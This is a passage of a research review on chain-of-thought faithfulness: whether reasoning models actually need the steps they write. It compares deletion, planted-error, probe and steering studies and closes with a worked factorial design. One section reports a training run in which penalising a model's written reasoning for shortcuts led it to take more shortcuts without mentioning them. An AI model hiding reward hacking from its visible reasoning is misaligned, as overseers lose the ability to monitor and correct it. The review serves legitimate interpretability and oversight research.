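The two R1 models in the table are distilled versions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained these smaller models using only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen-based versions learned from about 800,000 samples produced with R1. Since R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning, the smaller models may have picked up some of its habits by imitation. Their results still can't show how reinforcement learning affects a model's use of its own steps.

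Basu and Chakraborty also compare the 32-billion-parameter distilled model with DeepSeek-V3.2 and attribute the difference to training. But the distilled model started from a Qwen model and is about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.2, so the two differ in much more than reinforcement learning.

Some of the general-purpose models seem to be in the wrong group too. *Lie to Me* lists both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-120B had some of the lowest necessity in the study, so moving it to the other group would make the division between the groups less clear.

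xAI has not disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning for Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they classified the mode by its behaviour. They then use its low necessity as evidence that thinking without reinforcement learning is decorative, which is circular. Even by their own grouping, high necessity doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the group without it, Nemotron-Ultra reached 88.7% on word problems and six small models averaged 55%.

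That leaves o4-mini, which has the highest scores in the study.

### When a missing answer looks like a changed one

OpenAI doesn't show users o4-mini's full chain of thought, so outsiders can delete steps only from the visible reply that the model writes after reasoning. That reply can differ a good deal from the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found that open models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their thinking sections but only about 28.6% of their visible answers.

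After deleting a step, Basu and Chakraborty gave o4-mini the remaining steps and the full film review, so it could read the review and reason about it privately again. A capable model should nearly always reach the same verdict, yet o4-mini's verdict apparently changed 88% of the time.

Strangely, when the model had a single step and the full review, it gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Shuffling the steps removes no information, but it apparently changed the verdict 91% of the time.

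Many of the replies probably contained no usable verdict and were counted as changed, since a model seems unlikely to reverse its verdict so reliably. OpenAI's output limit for such models includes the private reasoning, so a low limit could have cut o4-mini off before it answered. A content filter may also have blocked some replies, since the researchers avoided film reviews in another test of o4-mini for that reason. If unusable replies were common, the 88% is weak evidence about whether o4-mini needed its steps.

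Scoring can greatly affect measured necessity. On the news classification task, the researchers' program first searched for category names incorrectly and gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%. After they fixed the error, the figure was 3.5%.

The distilled R1 models' scores above 90% on word problems are also surprising, because deleting one step usually leaves its result in a later step, and the model could still see the question. These models normally write at length before they answer, so they may have stopped early or given an intermediate number that the program took for the answer.

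Basu and Chakraborty provide separate evidence by measuring how much a model's attention to its reasoning changed when the sentences were shuffled, on the theory that a large difference means the model is responding to the content. They report that the R1 model, here the 7-billion-parameter distilled version, shows the largest differences. It did on film reviews, at 19 percentage points, but its average over five tasks was 9.8, compared with 10.0 for Qwen3-8B, so the attention results don't set the R1 model apart.

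### Why two tests disagree about distilled models

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also tests a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, which it likewise describes as trained by reinforcement learning. The model followed planted errors 2.7% of the time on general knowledge questions and 16.8% of the time on the harder BBH problems, far less often than Gemma or Llama.

For distilled R1 models on school word problems, the two studies point in opposite directions:

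| Study | Size of model | Result | What such a result usually suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | 32B and 70B | Deleting a step changed the answer 91% to 93% of the time | The steps matter |
| Jia and Mu | 7B | A planted error led to a wrong answer 5% of the time | The steps are decorative |

Both results could be right, because a model may need a correct written step and still be able to repair one that someone has changed. In the pencil problem, a model might fail to get 111 if someone deletes the multiplication and makes it answer immediately. If someone instead changes 102 to 104 and lets it continue, the same model might notice the mistake, redo the multiplication and get 111. Learning to imitate R1's frequent checks could produce this combination.

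The data don't establish that this happened. The models differ in size, and the deletion results may include unusable answers. Jia and Mu also planted their errors in the final solution, which the model writes after the thinking section. By then, the model has usually worked out its answer, and if it could still read the thinking section, it may have copied the answer from there. Their result is therefore little evidence about whether the model uses the steps in the thinking section.

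Jia and Mu attribute the model's habit of checking its work to reinforcement learning. But this model learned only by imitation, so any effect of reinforcement learning must have been indirect, through R1's examples.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing one model at different stages of training avoids many of these problems. Han and colleagues did this with two families of open models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and AI2's Olmo-3-7B. They collected 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. For each problem, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They then put this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking section and let the model continue.

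They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

- In its original response, the reasoning and the answer agreed.
- After the planted argument, they also agreed, or the model explained why it had changed position.
- The planted argument changed either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

The table shows how often each version was faithful.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
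|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered MiMo's score by 13.7 points and Olmo's by 10.5. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, so rewarding right answers isn't enough to explain the drop.

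Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards favour accurate answers but not coherent reasoning. They took a reward for reasoning steps from Open R1, an open reproduction of R1, and used it to score outputs from four distilled R1 models. Outputs whose reasoning and answer agreed scored 0.63 on average, while those whose reasoning and answer disagreed scored 0.67. This reward doesn't favour consistency, but the experiment doesn't show that training with it causes inconsistency.

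The third condition makes the drop hard to interpret. Suppose a model reads the planted argument, explains what is wrong with it and returns to its original answer. Neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so it counts as unfaithful under the paper's formula, even though it may have needed its own written steps to reject the argument. A model that became better at catching mistakes would therefore get a lower faithfulness score.

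The types of failure suggest that something like this happened in MiMo. The planted argument had no effect in about 37% of all cases after both kinds of training, compared with about 16% after reinforcement learning alone. The reasoning and answer also disagreed less often after the planted argument, at about 15% compared with 22%. The lower score therefore came from models keeping their original position, not from less coherent reasoning. These figures don't separate models that explained the flaw from models that ignored the argument.

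*Many Biases, One Circuit* also compares stages of training in its experiment with suggested answers. After preference training, writing out its reasoning made Tulu 60 percentage points less likely to adopt the suggested answer on arithmetic questions, and this reduction grew to 89 points after reinforcement learning. On knowledge questions, it grew only from 25 to 31 points. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the chain as a whole more influential on arithmetic in this model.

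This is compatible with the results for MiMo. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through a problem, its reasoning will protect it from both a user's suggestion and a planted argument. This protection counts as an effect of reasoning in the Tulu experiment but as a failure in Han's score.

### Recalled answers in distilled models

Wang and colleagues tried to separate reasoning from memory, using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In one test, they added a misleading cue to the end of a finished chain of thought, such as a sentence saying that a reliable expert suggests B. In another, they fine-tuned the model to memorise a wrong answer.

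Distilled R1 models followed both the cue and the planted memory more often than models that Wang's group classified as trained by reinforcement learning. They were also more likely to write reasoning that supported the memorised wrong answer. The researchers conclude that distilled models rely more on memory and are less confident in their reasoning.

In studies that plant errors, following the altered text counts as evidence that a model uses its reasoning, whereas Wang's group treat following a cue as evidence that it doesn't. Their interpretation makes sense because the cue isn't part of the argument. The model has a complete chain leading to A, followed by a sentence in favour of B. If it answers B, that sentence has outweighed the steps before it. If it answers A, it may be following the steps, or it may know the answer without them.

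The grouping is again uncertain. Wang's reinforcement learning group includes Qwen3 models of four sizes, from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), only the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models followed R1's training recipe, so the three smaller models may not belong in the group. The groups also started from different base models, which could affect how readily they give in.

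Reinforcement learning also takes different forms, and its effects are hard to predict. *Lie to Me* covers twelve open models, all trained with some form of it. When a hint changed their answers, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. Acknowledging a hint isn't the same as using the written steps, but a 50-point gap between two such models suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

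### Thinking mode

Some models let users turn long reasoning on or off. Du and colleagues compared the two settings in Qwen3-1.7B on AIME problems and school word problems. The model still wrote out solutions with thinking off, typically in dozens of steps, but it wrote hundreds of steps and sometimes over a thousand with thinking on.

Consequential steps made up a smaller share of the longer chains. With thinking mode on, 61% of responses were likely to succeed from the first step to the last, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

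This claim goes too far, as does their comparison of model sizes, because the model kept reasoning in every continuation they sampled. To test whether the model already had its answer, the researchers would have to make it answer immediately.

Longer chains would also be expected to have a lower share of consequential steps. Du's group excluded thinking responses with more than 600 steps, which made up 19% of the total. Those responses probably included many of the hardest problems, so excluding them would make success from the start look more common.

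Thinking mode made the model settle early on wrong answers more often. About 12% of its wrong answers were likely from the first step, compared with 1% to 3% for the Qwen3 models with thinking off. Some of its long chains therefore elaborate on a mistake the model was already likely to make.

Grok-4's reasoning mode lowered necessity from 7.2% to 1.4% on film reviews but raised it from 6.5% to 15.7% on word problems. Basu and Chakraborty emphasise the fall. If a model has already thought about a review before it writes the steps that researchers delete, those steps will affect its answer less, even if the earlier thinking was essential.

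### Training aimed at the text

Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning itself. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered performance. Another reward graded the safety of the whole response, including the reasoning. R1's training therefore put some direct pressure on the wording and content of its reasoning, as well as pressure to reach the right answer.

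*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty seems to have changed the model's written reasoning more than its behaviour. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

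The remaining steps may still have affected the answer, since the model could have kept using its calculations while leaving out its plan to take a shortcut. But if that plan had previously influenced the answer through the written text, it now had to do so through the activations or through sentences that looked innocent.

Pressure to be brief should have a different effect, because a model can drop steps it doesn't use without losing accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested a form of this pressure by removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 solutions to MATH problems and fine-tuning Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the shortened solutions. They compared this with two other ways of shortening the training examples. TokenSkip removes words that a separate model rates as unimportant, and ST-ICL uses concise solutions that the model writes when given examples.

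| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Low-scoring steps removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The number of tokens fell by one third on MATH and by 20% on GSM8K. The paper's stated 66% reduction for MATH seems to be the share of tokens that remained.

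The 11-point gain in accuracy on GSM8K is unexpected, since removing unused steps should save tokens without making a model better at word problems. The fine-tuning itself may have helped. To find out, the researchers would need to train separate copies of the model on the same 300 solutions, one with every step kept and one with random steps removed.

There is better evidence that the scores identify dispensable steps. Zhao's group removed steps from a larger Nemotron model's solutions and asked the model to answer from the rest. It kept most of its accuracy when they removed up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring. When they started with the highest-scoring steps, accuracy fell quickly. But the results for the retrained model cover only length and accuracy, so its shorter chains may still contain decorative steps.

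### Rewarding a model for needing its steps

Basu and Chakraborty propose a more direct method. During reinforcement learning, it removes a random step, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. They tried this on a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 word problems. The average reward was −0.14, or −0.13 with an added constraint, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone.

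They present this as a large improvement, but the methods reward different things, so the averages may not be comparable. They didn't test whether the trained model's steps had become more necessary.

The added constraint provides a clue. It concerns a quantity *V*, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities change when a step is missing:

*V* = average KL divergence between P(answer | question, all steps) and P(answer | question, all steps but one)

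KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and can never be negative. The researchers required *V* to stay above −0.05, so the model could not have broken the constraint whatever it learned. During training, *V* was about 0.0000035, so by the researchers' own measure, removing a step still barely changed the answer probabilities.

The goal is also questionable, because a model could earn the reward by giving a random answer whenever a step is missing. It would also lose reward for writing a check that lets it recover from a missing line, although such checks can make its answers more reliable. Basu and Chakraborty noticed a related risk in existing models. Those with higher SLRC scores tended to agree more often with a wrong conclusion attached to their own reasoning, though with only 11 models the correlation of 0.53 could be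 due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

Wang and colleagues' method, FARL, makes a model forget memorised answers during reinforcement learning. The model then can't get the reward by recalling an answer, which should push it to work the problem out. Compared with the base model, they report improvements of up to 47.8% in resistance to misleading cues, 22.8% in accuracy on tasks like those in training and 5.8% on other tasks. The higher accuracy on other tasks is a good sign that the model learned more than a way to pass the test. But resistance to misleading cues doesn't show that the model needs each of its own steps, since a model that ignored everything it wrote would resist the cues too.

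## Recognising decorative steps from the text or from activations

Intervention tests are slow and take a lot of compute. Du and colleagues measured each step's advantage (how much it changed the chance of the final answer) by having the model continue 50 times from every point in the chain, so a chain of 300 steps takes about 15,000 continuations. If researchers could recognise decorative steps from the text or from a model's activations, they could study far more problems and models. They would still need interventions to label some examples, so that they could check whether the method picks out the right steps.

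### Labelling the steps that matter

Even 50 continuations give only a rough estimate of how likely a model is to reach its final answer. If the true probability is 50% both before and after a step, the two estimates will often differ by 10 percentage points through luck. Comparing them can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more.

Du's group therefore used changepoint detection, which divides a chain into stretches where the chance stays roughly level and looks for jumps between them. Each estimate then uses every continuation in a stretch, which comes to 1,250 for a stretch of 25 steps. The group counted a jump that met their 10-point standard only if they could trace it to a single step.

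To check the labels, they divided the continuations into two halves and ran the whole procedure on one. Between 97% and 99% of the steps it picked out also met the standard in the other half. When they picked steps by comparing neighbouring points instead, only 10% to 36% did. The procedure misses many smaller effects, and in simulations it found only about half of the 15-point jumps. It also attributed a gradual rise to a single step in 81% of simulations where the rise took five steps. The label "consequential" is therefore fairly trustworthy, but some of the other 98% of steps also had a real effect.

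### What a reader can tell from the text

Because only about 2% of steps are consequential, a judge that never picked any would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used precision-recall area, which measures how well a judge ranks steps from most to least important. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. The area is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02.

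Even a judge given the true advantage of every step would score less than 1, because sampling noise affects some of the labels. To estimate this noise ceiling, the researchers ranked steps using half of the continuations and scored the ranking against labels from the other half.

The judges tested were language models, some with no training on labelled steps and others, called "critics", trained on them. All of them saw only text.

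| How the steps were ranked | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| At random | About 0.02 |
| Best untrained judge, familiar benchmarks | 0.065 |
| Best untrained judge, new benchmark | 0.080 |
| Trained critics, chains with right answers | 0.065–0.10 |
| Trained critics, chains with wrong answers | 0.18–0.32 |
| Noise ceiling | About 0.5–0.6 |

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, did three or four times better than chance but fell far below the ceiling. Larger judges did better when asked to rate a step's importance directly, but judges of every size did no better than chance when asked to estimate the probability of the final answer before and after each step.

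The critics' advantage on wrong answers may arise because the consequential step in those chains was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to recognise. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest on familiar benchmarks, Du's group found that 55% to 60% were consequential in chains with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% in chains with right answers. In chains with right answers, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the types of step most often consequential, but many of them have no effect.

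Two self-checks from the same geometry solution show the difficulty. In one, the model wondered whether it had set up the problem wrongly and decided to check again, which didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. In the other, described earlier, it wondered whether it had given point A the wrong coordinates, which raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues consider the two indistinguishable from the text alone. That is slightly overstated, because the second names a particular point, and a reader who worked through the geometry could find that the point was indeed in the wrong place. But the reader would then be solving the problem, and would still have to guess how likely the model was to find the mistake some other way.

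Advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which doesn't appear in the chain, so a judge could understand the argument perfectly and still do badly on this test. The results show that readers can't easily find turning points. They are weaker evidence on whether readers can recognise steps that a model doesn't use, because a step can be essential and still have no advantage. The critics also had little training data, since there were only 30 problems from each of five benchmarks and a fifth of the data was held back for testing. A 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as one with 27 billion, so a larger model alone is unlikely to help much.

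Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested readers on a different property, whether a step can be removed. They took mathematics solutions by five open models, kept only problems that the models couldn't solve without reasoning, and removed steps one at a time as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. They also required the shortened chain to remain fairly likely text for the model.

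The final chains kept 31% to 43% of their steps when Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which steps to remove first, but only 22% to 33% when the order was random. Random order removed more steps in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini was probably judging which steps the written argument needed. A model can often fill gaps in an argument itself, so it may not need a step that looks essential to a reader.

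### What different probes predict

Probes may do better than readers because they use the model's activations, but most probes in this field weren't trained to find decorative steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one of the few trained to predict a causal effect. The researchers copied activations from a chain of thought into a run where the model answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer.

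| Study | What the probe predicts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Which of four options the model will finally choose | The model's own final answers |
| Scalena and colleagues | Whether a forced answer would be unconfident, temporary or final | Forced answers after each sentence |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | Whether the model will bypass, correct or follow a planted error | A language model's reading of the continuation |
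| Nikankin and colleagues | Whether a step is removable | Removing steps, guided by the model's gradients |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* | Whether copying an activation gives the right direct answer | Activation patching |

The first two probes detect when an answer has settled. They can't show whether the model used the steps it wrote before then, so they miss earlier idle steps, such as an abandoned attempt at the problem.

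The probe in the last row comes closer to measuring causal weight, but it predicts whether copying an activation into a different run is enough to recover the answer. On average, copying an activation recovered the answer 17% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. An activation that fails this test could still have contributed to an answer that also needed other steps.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

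A probe for settled answers can still save computation. Boppana's probe was well calibrated, meaning its confidence closely matched how often it was right, both on general knowledge questions like those it was trained on and on graduate-level science questions. The researchers could therefore stop DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached a chosen confidence and use the probe's prediction as the answer. On general knowledge questions, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy.

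This method works only when the possible answers are known in advance. Scalena's group avoided that limit with a probe that predicts whether the current answer is final, rather than what the answer is. They trained the probe on MATH-500 and tested it on three other benchmarks, covering harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science. The probe signalled the commitment boundary, the point where the answer settles, after predicting "final" for two sentences in a row.

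| Model | Benchmark | Detected | Too early | Missed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Three new ones | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 6–35% |
| Gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Three new ones | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | Three new ones | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 13–55% |

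The probe transferred well to new kinds of problem and, oddly, did better on them for Gemma. But the detection rates make it look more precise than it was. The paper describes detection as a signal within two steps of the boundary, yet Gemma's median delay on the new benchmarks was 25% to 36% of the chain, which is more than two steps unless the chain is very short. On MATH-500, the detected, early and missed shares total between 98% and 103%, as they would if any signal after the boundary counted as a detection. The probe found the exact sentence at most 27% of the time.

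Stopping also reduced accuracy, by an amount that depended on the task. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final" prediction saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%, so the model evidently still needed some of the text after the probe's signal there.

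### How labels can inflate a probe's accuracy

Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations around a planted error to predict how the model would respond. They first labelled the responses with simple rules, such as counting any response that contained "wait" or "actually" as self-correction. A probe trained on these labels was 99.9% accurate. But some of the planted sentences contained correction words themselves, so the labels partly reflected which kind of error they had planted, and the probe could do well by recognising the kind of error. When a language model relabelled the responses, the same kind of probe, using the same activations, was only 75.0% accurate.

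Jia and Mu's best probe for all three responses reached 75.3%, about 8 percentage points more than always guessing the most common response. The new labels matched human judgement in only 76% of 500 cases. A probe for bypass alone scored 79.4% against the language model's labels but 66.7% against human labels on 198 continuations, where always guessing "bypass" would have scored 60.6%. On the hardest problems, BBH, it did worse than always guessing "bypass", which Jia and Mu attribute to too many school word problems in the training sample. The probe for error propagation did better, at 86.2%, and people and the language model agree much more about which responses belong in that category.

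Nikankin's probes were 80% to 84% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of important and removable steps. Gemini, given the same text, was right at most 60% of the time. Simple features such as a step's position, length and number of calculations predicted importance better than chance, but much worse than the probes did.

This comparison probably favours the probes. The researchers labelled a step removable if the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive later text is to each step, suggested that it had little influence on the answer. The gradients and activations come from the same model, so a probe might learn to predict the gradients without learning which steps the model needs. Nikankin's group recognised this risk and ran a control with other labels. The set of important steps may also be partly arbitrary, because removing steps in random order usually left chains only about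 2 to 4 percentage points longer, and in one case left them shorter. The probes' test also left out steps of medium importance, and the researchers seem to have split the data by step instead of by problem, so steps from one solution could appear in both training and testing.

They also had a second model read the first model's solutions, and a probe on the second model's activations could identify the important steps about as well as a probe on the first model's. The second model had only the text, so the text does contain much of the information, at least for this definition of importance. However, an untrained judge doesn't extract it when prompted.

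Much of the apparent conflict between that result and the poor performance of Du's trained critics on right answers comes from how rare important steps are. If a probe correctly classified 80% of both important and unimportant steps, and only 2% of steps were important, about 92% of the steps it flagged as important would be false alarms. On Nikankin's solutions, where roughly a quarter of the steps were important, about 43% would be.

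### Steering a model to use or ignore a step

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes of its own probes. One way to test whether a pattern matters is to add it to the activations or subtract it (steering) and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls whether the model uses a step. They averaged the activations for steps with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. In one test, the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and they added the direction at that step to see whether the error would now mislead it. In the other, an altered step had misled the model, and they subtracted the direction to see whether it would recover. They compared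 the results with the effect of a random vector of the same size. The ranges below cover three mathematics benchmarks and use the most effective layer.

| Model | Right answers that became wrong | With random vector | Wrong answers that became right | With random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, Qwen 7B | 50–56% | 2–4% | 54–69% | 21–30% |
| Distilled R1, Llama 8B | 14–38% | 3–5% | 35–54% | 21–48% |
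| Nemotron 1.5B | 36–60% | 5–22% | 55–91% | 45–77% |

Random vectors often made wrong answers right, so much of the apparent success in steering models to ignore a step may come from disturbing an unstable answer. The evidence that steering can make a model use a step looks stronger, because random vectors rarely made right answers wrong. The steering direction came from one benchmark and also worked on the other two and on commonsense questions. Adding it increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%, which fits the idea that it affects how much the model reads the step.

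However, Zhao's group counted any change from a right answer to a wrong one, even if the wrong answer didn't follow from the altered step. In some of these cases, steering may only have disrupted the calculation.

Jia and Mu also tried steering and found almost no effect. They steered along the direction their probe had learned for error propagation, at different strengths, in more than 11,000 generations. None of 726 attempts made a model that had bypassed an error follow it, and when the model had originally followed an error, its answer was still wrong about 94% of the time. Random directions gave similar results. Combining eight directions from a probe changed 14 of 57 error-following cases (about 25%) at the strongest setting, but almost none of the bypass cases.

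| | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small reasoning models | Gemma-2-9B, not specially trained to reason |
| Source of the direction | Difference between steps with very high and zero scores | Weights of a probe for error propagation |
| What they steered | The tokens of the altered step | The model's activations as it generated its continuation |
| Size of the change | The full difference between the two averages | Up to 10 units |
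| Test of success | An immediate answer changes between right and wrong | The model's response to the error changes |

Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Jia and Mu's changes may have been too small. Even random vectors changed many answers in Zhao's experiments but hardly any in Jia and Mu's, which suggests that the intervention barely affected Gemma. How they found the direction may matter too, since a probe's weights can separate two groups well without corresponding to anything the model uses. However, one of their sets of directions included a difference between averages, much like Zhao's, and that set did no better. The model may also recover from the steering if it is allowed to continue, so a change that would alter an immediate answer might disappear a few lines later.

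To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test both directions on the same models and planted errors, with both scaled to the same size relative to the model's normal activations. They would also have to record both an immediate answer and a free continuation, and check whether each wrong answer was the one the planted error implied. If Zhao's direction worked in both kinds of model and Jia and Mu's in neither, the choice of direction would probably explain the conflict. If both directions worked only on immediate answers, the test of success would explain it. If Zhao's direction produced mostly wrong answers unrelated to the planted error, it would be disrupting the model's reasoning, and researchers couldn't use it to identify which steps the model relies on.

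## How to search for the conditions systematically

To find a condition that makes decorative steps more common, researchers have to compare many chains of thought. If a researcher deletes the check from one solution to the pencil problem and the answer stays at 111, the model probably didn't need the check there. But the check might have had no effect because the problem was easy, because the prompt suggested an answer, or because the model had learned to end every solution with a check. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same. Methods that explain a single chain, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, can supply the measurements for this comparison but can't replace it.

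### What to settle before comparing

Researchers have to use the same measure and the same definition of a step in every condition. They should also record how many steps do causal work, because the share that do none can change when a model simply writes more or fewer steps.

Researchers also need to know how often the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) measured this for eleven models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. The models had to decode hints, for example by multiplying two large numbers. The hints used five kinds of code at three levels of difficulty. The models decoded nearly all the hints when they could reason in writing, so differences in how much writing helped came from how well they did without it. On the multiplication codes, writing raised the share of hints decoded by at most 12 percentage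 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5.

Most models' accuracy without written reasoning hardly changed from one difficulty level of a code to the next, so the levels that researchers thought were harder weren't much harder for those models. A study that relied on these labels could conclude that difficulty has no effect when it had barely varied difficulty.

Unfinished answers can also distort these figures. Dhoot and colleagues left them out of their main results. When the researchers counted those answers as wrong, one of Gemini 3.5 Flash's results became a 25-point loss from reasoning, because the model often ran out of tokens before it answered.

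Each comparison needs at least two tests that tend to err in opposite directions. A test's bias cancels out if it is equally strong in every condition, but it can look like an effect if it varies between them. For example, in the lookup experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, the gap between text editing and patching shrank from 20 points to 7 as the problems got longer, so their estimates of the effect of length would differ by about 13 points. If a condition changes the results of both tests in the same direction, the bias of one test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

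### A worked design

In a factorial design, researchers test every combination of the factors they are studying. This shows whether one factor changes the effect of another, which they would miss if they varied one factor at a time.

Suppose researchers want to know how difficulty, a cue and reinforcement learning affect the share of decorative steps. They take two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model, from before and after reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, they choose easy problems that it nearly always solves without writing, and hard problems that it rarely solves that way but usually solves in writing. Half the problems come with a cue suggesting a wrong answer. That makes eight combinations, or cells, with 200 problems in each. The model writes four chains for every problem, and the researchers measure the decorative share of each chain. These are the average shares,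 with invented numbers:

| Problems | Before, no cue | Before, cue | After, no cue | After, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 24% | 42% |

The main effect of the cue is the average of the four cells with it minus the average of the four without it, or 54% − 37% = 17 points. On easy problems the cue adds 10 points at both checkpoints. On hard problems it adds 30 points before reinforcement learning and 18 after, an average of 24. The interaction between cue and difficulty is the average effect on hard problems minus the average effect on easy ones, or 24 − 10 = 14 points.

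The average share is 45% before reinforcement learning and 46% after. Researchers who compared only these averages would find almost no effect of training, even though training cut the cue's effect on hard problems by 12 points.

To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers have to allow for the fact that four chains for the same problem tend to resemble each other. Suppose the problems in a cell have true shares with a standard deviation of 20 points, and individual chains vary around their problem's share by another 20. The standard error of a cell's average is then:

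√[(20² + 20²/4) / 200] ≈ 1.6 points

If they treated the 800 chains as independent, they would get √[(20² + 20²) / 800] = 1.0 and would be too confident. With different problems in every cell, the correct figure gives these results:

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the cue | 17 points | 15 to 19 |
| Extra effect of the cue on hard problems | 14 points | 10 to 18 |
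| Reduction in that extra effect after reinforcement learning | 12 points | 3 to 21 |

The margin of error doubles from each row to the next, so a study large enough to measure a main effect may be too small to measure an interaction. Adding more chains per problem would help little, since even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of a cell only from 1.6 to 1.4. Doubling the number of problems would reduce it to 1.1. The researchers could also present each problem both with and without the cue. If this completely cancelled out each problem's own tendency, the margin of error for the cue's effect would fall from about 2 points to 1.

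*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* includes a check for repeated measurements of this kind. When Jia and Mu combined their 28,584 continuations into 7,104 problems, difficulty still accounted for nearly all the explained deviance.

The design would produce 6,400 chains, or 192,000 steps if each chain has 30. The cost of testing them depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Model calls for all 192,000 steps |
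|---|---|
| Deleting each step once and scoring the original text | About 0.2 million short calls |
| True-Thinking Score, with four forced answers per step | About 0.8 million short calls |
| Resampling 50 continuations from each point | Nearly 10 million full continuations |

Resampling only two randomly chosen steps per chain, 50 times before and 50 times after each step, would take 1.28 million continuations. The estimates for individual chains would be rougher, but the researchers could still compare the cells.

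### Why the share of explained variance can mislead

Studies often report how much of the explained variance comes from each factor. In a balanced design with two levels per factor, a main effect contributes the square of half its size. In the example, difficulty has a main effect of 23 points, so it contributes 11.5², or about 132. The cue contributes 8.5², or about 72. All the effects and interactions together contribute about 224, so difficulty accounts for 59% of the explained variance and the cue for 32%.

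Now suppose the researchers choose much easier problems for the easy group, and the decorative share rises by 30 points in all four of those cells. The main effect of difficulty becomes 53 points, and its contribution becomes about 702 out of a new total of 794. Difficulty accounts for 88% of that total and the cue for 9%, even though the cue still adds 17 points.

The percentages therefore depend on how far apart the researchers set the levels of each factor, as in Jia and Mu's comparison of very easy and very hard problems. An effect reported in percentage points, with its interval and a description of the levels, is easier to interpret.

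### How the choice of sample creates or hides effects

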